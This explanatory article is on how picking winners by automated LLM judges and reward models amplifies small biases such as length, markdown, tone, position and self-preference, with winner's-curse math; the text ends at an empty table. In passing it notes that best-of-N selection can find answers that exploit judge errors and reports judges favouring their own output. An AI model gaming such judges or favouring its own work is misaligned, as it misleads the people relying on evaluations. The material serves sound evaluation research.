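# How Selecting Winners Amplifies Small Biases in Automated Judges

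## Automated judges and the ways their scores pick winners

An automated judge is a language model or a trained reward model that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems in place of a person. Developers use judges to measure how good a system is, and increasingly to choose between options. A judge's scores can determine which of several answers a user sees, which checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) a team keeps, which prompt wording a product uses, and which model ranks first. Each option in such a choice is a candidate, and its true quality is the score it would get from the standard the judge stands in for, such as expert opinion or a check that the answer is correct.

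Automated judges make small errors when they score quality. These may not matter much for measurement, since an error of a point or two barely changes an average over a thousand outputs. But when the scores are used to pick a winner, an output may win only because of such an error.

### What a judge is and why people use one

The simplest judge is an ordinary chat model with instructions. A developer either gives it a question, an answer and a description of what counts as good, and asks for a number, or gives it two answers and asks which is better. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) calls these the pointwise and pairwise forms. The two forms can overlap. The evaluation software presented in *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge to score both answers from 0 to 10, then converts the difference into a probability of winning. At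 the default setting, a one-point lead gives an answer a 57% chance of being better, and a five-point lead gives it an 82% chance.

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, each labeled with the one people preferred, until the preferred answer tends to score higher. The trained model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes as proportional to some aspects of the text's quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that in the usual design, only differences between scores predict which answer people would prefer, so a score of 3.1 is informative only when compared with another answer's score, such as 2.4.

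People use language models as judges because the alternatives are narrow or slow. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three kinds of grader. Program code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but fails valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Human experts give the best verdicts but are the slowest and most expensive. Models can grade open-ended work at scale, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Models are also inexpensive to use. Lushtaku and colleagues paid between 25 cents and about 4 dollars for 1,000 judgements, depending on the model. Checks on these judges have not kept pace with their use. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026), a survey of 14,171 papers on language processing, found language-model judges in more than 40% of the 2025 papers on dialogue generation, while fewer than 8% of papers compared such judges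 with human evaluators.

### Quality, bias and noise

One line of notation covers a judge's errors:

S = Q + B + E

S is the score and Q is the true quality. B is systematic bias, which is error that correlates with a feature of the candidate, such as its length. E is noise, which is random error that averages out over repeated judgements.

Suppose a judge marks answers out of 100 and gives long answers 2 points more than they deserve. Its marks also vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5, so about two in three fall within 5 points of their average. A short answer has a true quality of 71 and a long one a true quality of 70. If the judge marks each answer m times, the standard deviation of the average is 5/√m, which is 5 points for one judgement, 1 point for 25 and half a point for 100. Averaging does not reduce the 2-point length bias, so the short answer's average settles at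 71 and the long answer's at 72.

Collecting more marks therefore makes things worse here. If the noise follows a bell curve, the long answer wins 56% of the time with one mark each, 76% with 25 marks each and 92% with 100. Averaging more marks brings the score closer to Q + B, which Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the apparent quality in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They prove the corresponding result for rankings built from comparisons, which is that if bias puts a pair in the wrong order, no number of further comparisons will correct it. In their experiment with 30 answers of known quality, the top five chosen by simple counting stopped improving as comparisons accumulated for several of the cheaper judges, because it had converged on the wrong five.

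Real judges can give different verdicts when they see the same answers again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, so this is a hard test. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran GPT-4.1 as a judge on 500 fixed pairs, at the setting meant to make its output repeatable, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed. The overall score moved by only about one point, because nearly as many verdicts shifted one way as the other. That was still enough to change the model's rank, which was 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 over three identical runs. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier.

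A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judges mark 977 Portuguese essays three times each and split the variation in the marks by source. Reruns of the same judge on the same essay accounted for 7.8% of the variation, differences in overall strictness between judges for 16.7%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for another 14.3%. Averaging reruns can reduce only the 7.8%, which Sunkavalli says "sharpens a biased number". In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores similarly varied two to four times as much between judges as between reruns of one judge.

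Strictness is the larger of the two differences between judges, but it doesn't affect which essay a single judge picks. If the judge marks every essay 100 points too low, the order stays the same. Bias changes the winner only when it differs between candidates, so disagreement about particular essays is more worrying. Measuring that disagreement still wouldn't reveal a bias that all twelve judges share, because it would look like a real difference between essays.

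What a team repeats also matters. When the candidate is a single answer, the team can only rerun the judge on that answer, and a judge that misreads a step in the argument will probably misread it again. When the candidate is a prompt, a checkpoint or a model, the team can judge its output on new questions, and such misreadings average out with the rest of the noise. But a model that always writes at length still gets its 2 points for length on every new question.

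### Five procedures

Adaptive selection is any procedure that uses judge scores to choose what to keep or what to evaluate next. It has five common forms, and in each, N is the number of candidates.

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) explains that a larger N raises both the expected score and the computation required. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a larger N can also make it easier to find an answer that exploits the judge's errors.

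In a knockout tournament, the judge only compares the same N answers in pairs. The winner of each match advances, and the last answer left is the output, so eight answers need seven matches over three rounds. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) describes a version in which several prompted judges vote on each match, and each judge sees the pair in both orders to offset any position bias.

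Arena-style rating usually ranks whole models. Two models answer the same question, and a person or a judge picks the better answer or calls a tie. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results of many such battles gives an estimate of each model's strength, as in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). These ratings are often reported in Elo points, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of battles. The same judge can be used in several procedures. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, uses one reward model for both Elo ratings and knockout tournaments.

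A bandit algorithm allocates a fixed budget of evaluations step by step among a list of options, called arms, favoring those that look most promising. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) applies a form of this to prompts. Each round evaluates every surviving prompt and drops the weakest, until only one is left.

A repeated improvement loop makes its own candidates from a single starting point, such as a prompt or a piece of code. In each round of the loop in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), a model proposes a changed version, a gate compares it with its parent and accepts or rejects it, and a selector picks the parent for the next round. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other loops that keep a population of candidates and produce the next generation from the fittest. When a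 judge supplies the scores, the final version descends from many successive winners by that judge's standard.

### Three measures of what goes wrong

Overstatement is the winner's score minus its true quality. It shows how far to distrust the winning score, and it can be large even when the judge has no bias, an effect known as the winner's curse. Selection loss is the true quality of the best available candidate minus that of the chosen one. The share of winners that have the feature the judge favours takes many selections to measure. If half of all candidates are long but nine in ten winners are, length is helping to decide the result, unless long answers really are better.

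The three can differ. The table shows four answers scored by the judge from the earlier example, in two runs that differ only in their noise.

| Answer | Length | True quality | Bias | Run 1: noise | Run 1: score | Run 2: noise | Run 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 80 | 0 | +8 | **88** | −7 | 73 |
| 2 | long | 74 | +2 | −3 | 73 | −2 | **74** |
| 3 | short | 72 | 0 | +1 | 73 | −1 | 71 |
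| 4 | long | 70 | +2 | +4 | 76 | +1 | 73 |

In run 1, the best answer wins with a score of 88. The selection loss is zero, but the score overstates the answer's true quality by 8 points. In run 2, answer 2 wins with a score equal to its true quality, so the overstatement is zero. The selection loss is 6 points, but the team can't see this from the winning score.

If the team averages over enough runs, the four scores settle at 80, 76, 72 and 72. Answer 1 wins every time because the 2-point bias toward long answers is too small to close the 6-point gap in true quality between answers 1 and 2. If the true qualities are instead 80, 79, 78 and 77, with the same lengths, the averages settle at 80, 81, 78 and 79, and answer 2 wins every time. The overstatement is 2 points and the selection loss is only 1. Yet over a thousand prompts with answers spaced like these, long answers would make up half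 the candidates and all of the winners. A team that wants one good answer could accept this, but a team that trains its next model on the winners would teach it to write long answers.

A team cannot tell which of these situations it is in from a judge's average agreement with people. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 mark four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its marks had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, which many teams would accept, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to a single prompt. Picking the answer with the top mark captured only 21% of the gain of perfect selection over a random pick. Coarse marks made selection worse, because two-thirds of the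 comparisons between similar answers ended in a tie.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a loop that repeatedly revised a computer-readable copy of a table. Later versions were sometimes better than the first, but no method of choosing by the judge's scores beat keeping the first version on both datasets tested. Kim argues that rough agreement over many outputs may be enough to evaluate a system, but that selection requires a judge that can reliably rank slightly different versions of the same thing.

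The same judge's 2-point bias decided the winner when the answers were close together but did no harm when they were widely spaced. Whether a small bias decides the result after selection depends on how close together the best candidates are, on N and m, and on whether each winner becomes the starting point for the next round.

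## Which biases judges show and how large they are

The examples above use an invented 2-point bias toward long answers. Real judges have several biases at once, and the size of each bias depends on the judge, the answers it compares and, more than one might expect, how researchers define the bias.

In 2023 Zheng and colleagues, who popularized language-model judges, reported that these judges favored answers based on their position in the prompt, their length, and whether the judge had written them. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. In 2025 a benchmark called CALM collected twelve such biases. Developers have since replaced the models these papers tested, and some of the findings no longer hold.

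In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff repeated nine of CALM's tests on seven language-model judges, five of them from 2026. Each test starts from a question with two answers, one of which the dataset marks as better. They change one thing that should not matter, such as the order of the answers, and measure the share of verdicts that change. They then subtract the share that changes when the judge sees the same prompt again. If 26 verdicts in 100 change after the alteration and 10 in 100 change on a plain repeat, the excess is 16 in 100. They call an effect a bias only when its whole 95% interval lies above 5 in 100.

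### Length

Three studies from 2026 differ on how answer length affects judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges and found almost no length effect in any of them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that some judges strongly prefer longer answers, while others are neutral or lean slightly toward shorter ones. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found that all five of their judges were biased against longer answers.

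The choice of judges cannot explain all of this, because Norman and colleagues' 21 models include all five that Soumik tested. Llama 3.3 70B showed the strongest preference for long answers in Soumik's data, at +0.44 on a scale from −1 to +1. The same model scored 0.001 in Norman and colleagues' audit, which measured something different under the same name.

Norman and colleagues took 2,391 existing pairs of chat answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench and computed the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, so length alone predicts almost nothing about these judges' verdicts on ordinary pairs. This doesn't rule out a length bias. The answers were unaltered, so one might be longer because it covers more or because it repeats itself. A judge that rewards fuller answers and marks down repetition could show a correlation near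 zero while reacting to length in both cases. And if the longer answers in such a set tend to be better, an unbiased judge should show a positive correlation. The audit also used a single prompt, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off, and Norman and colleagues warn against generalizing from it.

Soumik instead held the content fixed, pairing 50 short answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that elaborated without adding facts. The correct verdict is a tie, so bias is measured as the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 had the highest score, at +0.44. The two Gemini judges also favored the longer version, with +0.40 for 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for 2.5 Flash, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a margin of six verdicts, which could easily be chance. The positive scores are too large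 for that, although Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, so the two Gemini judges may partly have been responding to Gemini's prose. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was the longer one with its end cut off. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs, so even the judges that favored the padded answers can recognize missing content.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether padding can change a judge's verdict when one answer is better. They used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions from CALM, in which one answer is clear and the other deliberately muddled. Before any padding, the 2026 judges chose the clear answer 94% to 98% of the time. CALM's original test pads only the muddled answer, which changed 0 to 3 verdicts in 100. That test cannot detect a bias against padding, because the judges already rejected the muddled answer in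 nearly every pair. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the clear answer instead, 10 to 19 verdicts in 100 changed, depending on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model in the same experiment, favors padding in either answer.

The three results are therefore compatible. Length predicts little about a judge's choice across ordinary pairs, several judges from 2024 and 2025 preferred a padded copy of an answer to the original, and judges from late 2026 penalize padding, sometimes enough to reverse a correct verdict. GPT-4o, the only model in all three studies, is close to neutral in each.

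The new penalty is less clearly an error. The judges had instructions to ignore length, and the padded answer still contained the clearer explanation. But a human reader might also deduct something for sentences that add nothing, and Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human verdicts on the padded pairs. In the notation S = Q + B + E, B includes only the part of the deduction that experts would not make. It seems clear, though, that the sign of B can change from one judge to the next. A team that replaces its judge may go from selecting wordy candidates to selecting terse ones without changing its instructions.

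None of these findings cover current reward models. Lukassen and colleagues left them out because five of the nine tests cannot apply to a model that scores each answer separately. They cite a finding that reward models favor longer responses, but it dates from 2024.

### Formatting, tone and citations

The largest effects in the recent studies come from presentation. Soumik also gave the five judges the same content twice, once as plain prose and once in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and bulleted lists. Measured as length was, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Every judge except Llama 3.3 had a stronger preference on formatting than on length.

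To check whether markdown is easier to read, which would justify the judges' preference for it, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Two readers and 30 pairs are a small sample, but the gap is wide enough that formatting probably influences the judges more than it influences people.

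Emotional tone had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful without changing their conclusions, and the 2026 judges changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts. Almost all of the harm occurred when the better answer was rewritten. Its share of the verdicts then fell by 55 to 77 percentage points, whereas rewriting the worse answer made a difference of at most 4 points. Some of this effect may come from lost clarity rather than tone, because the better answers were better because they were clear, and an angry or fearful rewrite is often less clear. Differences between individual rewrites accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts changed, with some rewrites changing almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Such shared errors limit how much a panel of judges can average out.

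Results for citations are similar. Adding a made-up source to the better answer changed 26% to 35% of the 2026 judges' verdicts, nearly always against the answer with the citation. CALM described judges in 2025 as favoring answers with citations, so the effect has reversed. Some of the made-up sources were absurd, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela on how a young bird leaves its nest. A judge that marks down such an answer may be judging well, and nobody has yet run the test with real citations.

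Other cues now have little effect on verdicts. A note claiming that up to 90% of people prefer the worse answer changed 1 to 6 verdicts in 100, as did attaching a famous model's name to the worse answer. Notes about an assistant's supposed identity, such as its sex or religion, changed at most 2 in 100, about as many as a neutral note calling the assistant a software engineer.

### Position

Some of the newest judges show almost no order effect. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, GPT-4o changed 21, and the five 2026 judges each changed between 1 and 6.

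The improvement is uneven. Norman and colleagues showed judges every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate for one position departed from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed by 0.2 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4. The largest departures came from two small or inexpensive models, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B at 19.2, which means that one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. But GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both recent and capable, departed by 8.3 and 9.4 points, more than several small models. Norman and colleagues had predicted that judges of this kind would stay below 5 points. Switching off the models' built-in reasoning may have contributed to the larger bias.

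Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in all five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias was probably this small because Soumik tested it with two identical answers and allowed a tie, and a judge can see that identical texts are equal. Order can affect the verdict more when the answers differ and neither is plainly better.

Weaker judges show more position bias on harder comparisons. Norman and colleagues also counted how often swapping the answers reversed a judge's verdict. The median judge reversed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench.

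*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to distinguish reversals caused by noise from those caused by position. Suppose a judge has a real preference between two answers and picks the preferred one with probability p in either order. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Four older families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) reversed 55.4% of pairs overall, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%. Noise alone cannot produce Gemma 2's rate, but a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce it.

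Running the same prompt again does not expose position bias, because a judge can favor the same position on every run. Qwen 3 8B, which had the strongest position bias in Norman and colleagues' audit, also had one of the highest rates of agreement with itself, at 0.992.

Position bias may also return with cheaper judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. A typical 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% to 24% of the typed models' verdicts, more than for any of the 2026 language models, even though every prompt told the judges to ignore the order.

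### Why a raw gap is not self-preference

Self-preference is the hardest of these biases to measure, because nobody can add it to an answer the way one adds padding. The obvious method compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores it gives other models' answers. In the notation of the previous section, averaged over many questions, the difference is:

(average score of own answers) − (average score of others) = (Q_own − Q_others) + (B_own − B_others)

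Comparing a judge's average score for its own answers with its average for other models' answers removes noise and the judge's overall strictness, but not differences in quality. A strong model writes better answers than its rivals, so it will score its own answers higher even if it judges fairly. A weak model can favor itself and still show no gap, because the extra points only offset the lower quality of its answers.

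*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B in 52.3% of comparisons. Three other models, used together as a reference, preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Measured against that reference, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more than half the time.

Awuni and colleagues show how misleading the raw gap can be. They had judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. They were testing for family preference, meaning extra support for answers from models in the judge's own family. Support is the share of comparisons won, with a tie counting as half a win. The table shows the calculation for two of the families.

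| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the family's answers from its own judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| That judge's average support for the other three families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Raw gap | +16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Support for the same answers from the other three judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Gap with the answers held fixed | **+7.6 points** | **+7.6 points** |

The raw gap is close to a measure of answer quality, since its correlation with the strength of a family's answers is 0.95 across the four families. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, but the other judges also rate Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Comparing different judges' scores for the same answers keeps quality equal on both sides of the subtraction. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families by the same amount.

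### What remains after controlling for quality

Chen and colleagues measure self-preference by taking the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its own answers and subtracting the share in which reference judges prefer those answers. The reference judges are a panel of three models, which agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 test items. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B favored its own answers by 21.6 percentage points, Llama-3.1-70B by 0.4, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by 41.7. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased.

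Subtracting a reference panel's preference rate from the judge's corrects for differences in answer quality, but it can make a judge's inability to assess quality look like self-preference. Suppose the panel prefers a weak model's answers in only 8% of comparisons, and that model, acting as judge, picks at random because it cannot tell good answers from bad. It will choose its own answers half the time, so the subtraction yields 42 points of self-preference even though the judge has none.

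Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed the Evaluator Quality Baseline to remove this effect. They take only questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong or inferior, and record how often the judge votes for it anyway. Then they replace that answer with another model's answer that lost to the same opponent on the same question, and ask the judge again. They count only the difference between the two rates as self-preference, because a judge that votes for the other model's losing answers just as often is misjudging hard questions, not favoring itself.

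On Chen and colleagues' own data for general instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own losing answers 49.8% of the time, close to random guessing. It voted for other models' losing answers about as often, a difference of −0.2 points. The trend with size also reversed, with the corrected figure rising from −2.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4.9 for the 7-billion, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. The small models had looked biased because they were poor judges. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favored their own answers.

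Across the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty and leave 10.4% as a possible bias, but results varied widely. In many experiments, accounting for uncertainty reduced measured self-preference by more than 100%, because the judge voted for its own losing answers less often than for other models' losing answers. For GPT-4, the difference was 22.8 points on one set of news summaries. Llama 3.3 70B, however, still favored its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Matching is imperfect because two answers can lose to the same opponent by different margins, although stricter matching gave consistent results. The judges in these experiments are mostly models from 2024 or earlier.

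Results for model families were more consistent on Awuni and colleagues' corrected measure. All four families favored their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and by 6.7 overall. The effect barely changed when they controlled for answer length, style and human verdicts on a subset of the pairs. It may be an underestimate, because they counted a pair as a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict, which erases any family preference in that pair. For comparison, the median gap between neighbors in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known automated ranking, was 1.09 points. The two scales differ, but a family bias of this size could plausibly reorder such a list.

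Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. A judge predicts text from its own family more easily, assigning each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability on average. Adding this predictability to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues stress that this is an association, since something else might make the text both more predictable and more appealing.

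*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference on average. Ten recent models each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from a common list of 200, and then all ten scored every set from 1 to 7 without knowing who had picked it. The raw gaps were large and ran in both directions. GPT-5.5 scored its own sets 0.86 points higher than other models' sets, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. After a regression controlled for each judge's strictness and the general quality of each model's choices, the average effect of scoring one's own work was +0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

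That estimate leaves out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Including them raises it to +0.181. In a version of the model that keeps all ten judges but lets self-preference differ between them, the average was again not significant, but individual judges varied around it with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points. The null result therefore applies to the ten judges together, and a team that uses one of them cannot assume that its judge has no self-preference.

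The result is compatible with the family preference that Awuni and colleagues found. The story ingredients were ready-made sentences, identical for every model, so a judge could not favor a model because its wording was familiar. Together, the two studies suggest that any self-preference depends largely on how an answer is written. The studies also used different judges and tasks, which could explain why their results differ, and nobody has yet applied the family comparison to the judges of late 2026.

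Telling a judge whose work it is reading clearly affects its scores. When Chae and colleagues labeled a set "your own selection", scores were 0.43 points higher than when they attributed the same set to another language model. It made no difference whether the label was true. With research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Blind comparison avoids this problem, but it remains in systems that ask a model to improve "your previous answer" and then score the result.

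### Which biases can change the winner

A bias can change which candidate wins only if it affects some candidates more than others, so being equally strict with every candidate doesn't change the winner. Biases about padding, formatting and tone usually can, because answers vary in all three even when one model wrote them all.

The effects of the other biases depend on the procedure. If a model generates all the answers in best-of-N sampling and then judges them itself, any general preference for its own work applies to every candidate and cancels out. When the model ranks its own answers against those of other models, the same preference gives its answers an advantage. Position bias favors a slot in the prompt, so randomizing the order turns it into extra noise. But if a loop always shows the old version before the new one, the bias favors the same version in every round.

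The studies report their results in different units, such as correlations and changed verdicts per 100, which can't all be reliably converted into points of B. In the table, "verdicts" means the number of changed verdicts per 100 above the number expected by chance.

| Bias | Best current estimate | Judges and unit | Differs between candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 10 to 19 on the better answer, 0 to 3 on the worse | Five 2026 language models, verdicts (Lukassen and colleagues) | Yes |
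| Length in ordinary pairs | Below 0.011 | 21 language models, correlation with the verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Yes |
| Markdown | +0.10 to +0.76 | Five models from 2024–25, share for markdown minus share for plain prose (Soumik) | Yes |
| Emotional tone | 29 to 38, possibly including lost clarity | Five 2026 language models, verdicts (Lukassen and colleagues) | Yes |
| Invented citation | 26 to 35 on the better answer | Five 2026 language models, verdicts (Lukassen and colleagues) | Yes |
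| Position, newest judges | 1 to 6 | Five 2026 language models, verdicts (Lukassen and colleagues) | Only if the order is fixed |
| Position, wider range of judges | 0.2 to 19.2 | 21 language models, points away from a 50% win rate (Norman and colleagues) | Only if the order is fixed |
| Family preference | 3.4 to 8.4 | Four older open-weight families, percentage points of support (Awuni and colleagues) | If candidates come from different families |
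| Self-preference, written answers | −23 to +23, about a tenth of the raw rate on average | Mostly older models, percentage points of votes for losing answers (Roytburg and colleagues) | If only some candidates are the judge's own |
| Self-preference, no wording to recognize | +0.003 | Eight recent language models, points on a 7-point scale (Chae and colleagues) | If only some candidates are the judge's own |
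| "Your own" label | +0.43 | Ten recent language models, points on a 7-point scale (Chae and colleagues) | If the labels differ |

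## The winner's curse when the judge makes only random errors

If a judge has no bias, then B = 0 and S = Q + E, so every candidate's score is correct on average. The highest score is still too high on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error is positive. Economists and statisticians described this effect decades before anyone used a language model as a judge.

### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

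Thaler (1988) credits the idea of the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. When several companies bid for the same tract, each must estimate its value. The estimates may be right on average, but the highest bidder is usually one that guessed too high. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes the engineers as saying that a company "tends to win tracts (or prizes) which it has overvalued". Thaler suggests demonstrating this by auctioning a jar of coins to a class. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

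Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the winner's curse also applies without rival bidders, when one person estimates the value of several options and takes the best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

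Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the noise need not be normal and the options need not be equal. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the one with the highest true quality. Then:

S_w − Q_w ≥ S_w − Q_b ≥ S_b − Q_b

The first step holds because no candidate has higher quality than b, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than w. The noise in b's score averages zero, so the right-hand side does too, and the overstatement on the left therefore averages zero or more.

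The same line also limits the selection loss. The left term exceeds the middle term by Q_b − Q_w, which is the selection loss, and the middle term averages at least zero. So with unbiased scores, the average selection loss is never larger than the average overstatement. A team that can estimate how much its winning scores are inflated can use that estimate as an upper bound on its average loss from picking the wrong candidates.

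### How the overstatement grows with the number of candidates

The size of the effect depends on κ_N (kappa), the average value of the largest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw is below x, the chance that the largest of N draws is below x is Φ(x)^N. The mean of this distribution is κ_N, which is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

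If all N candidates are equally good, and the noise in one judgement has standard deviation σ_E, then averaging m judgements per candidate gives:

average overstatement = κ_N × σ_E / √m

de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, derive this formula and show that equal candidates are the worst case. The winner's error can never be larger than the largest of the N errors, and when the candidates are tied, the one with the largest error always wins.

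The table applies the formula to the judge from the first section, whose marks have a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Candidates (N) | κ_N | Overstatement, m = 1 | m = 25 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

κ_N grows slowly. Going from 16 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles the overstatement, while halving it takes four times as many judgements per candidate. The number of judgements can therefore matter more than the number of candidates. The best of four candidates with one judgement each has a more inflated score than the best of 1,000 with 25 each.

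### What changes when some candidates are better

Smith and Winkler also gave their three options different true values, −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a noise of 1. A simulation error made the overstatements printed for this case in the 2006 paper wrong. Their 2007 correction gives the right ones, but later material, including Ben-Haim's notes, still reproduces the old figure.

| Gap between options (Δ) | Overstatement as first printed | Corrected overstatement | Chance of picking the best |
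|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | **0.85** | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | **0.78** | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | **0.54** | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | **0.21** | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | **0.07** | 98% |

The correction matters in practice because a gap as large as the noise removes only about a third of the overstatement, rather than the three-quarters or so calculated from the original numbers.

Selection loss, by contrast, is largest when the gap between candidates is about as large as the noise. With no gap, the loss is zero because every choice is equally good. At a gap of 1, the decision maker picks a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so the average loss is at least 0.27. By the proof above, it is at most 0.54. At a gap of 3, it is no more than 0.07.

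### Quality and noise that both follow a bell curve

Usually nobody knows the gaps in advance, and the candidates come from some process that produces better and worse ones. Suppose their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_Q. The scores then have the same mean and a larger standard deviation, σ_S, where σ_S² = σ_Q² + σ_E²/m. The share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences is:

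r = σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²/m)

The highest of N scores averages μ + κ_N σ_S. Among all candidates with a given score S, the average true quality is μ + r(S − μ), a standard property of normal distributions. If r is 0.5, candidates that score 10 points above the mean are on average only 5 points better than the mean. Putting the winning score into this expression gives the winner's average quality as μ + r κ_N σ_S, and therefore:

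average overstatement = (1 − r) κ_N σ_S

The best available candidate has an average quality of μ + κ_N σ_Q. Since r σ_S equals √r σ_Q, the difference from the winner's quality is:

average selection loss = (1 − √r) κ_N σ_Q

Here are the results for candidates with a mean quality of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, marked by the same judge as before. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

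| N | m | Winning score | Winner's quality | Best available | Overstatement | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
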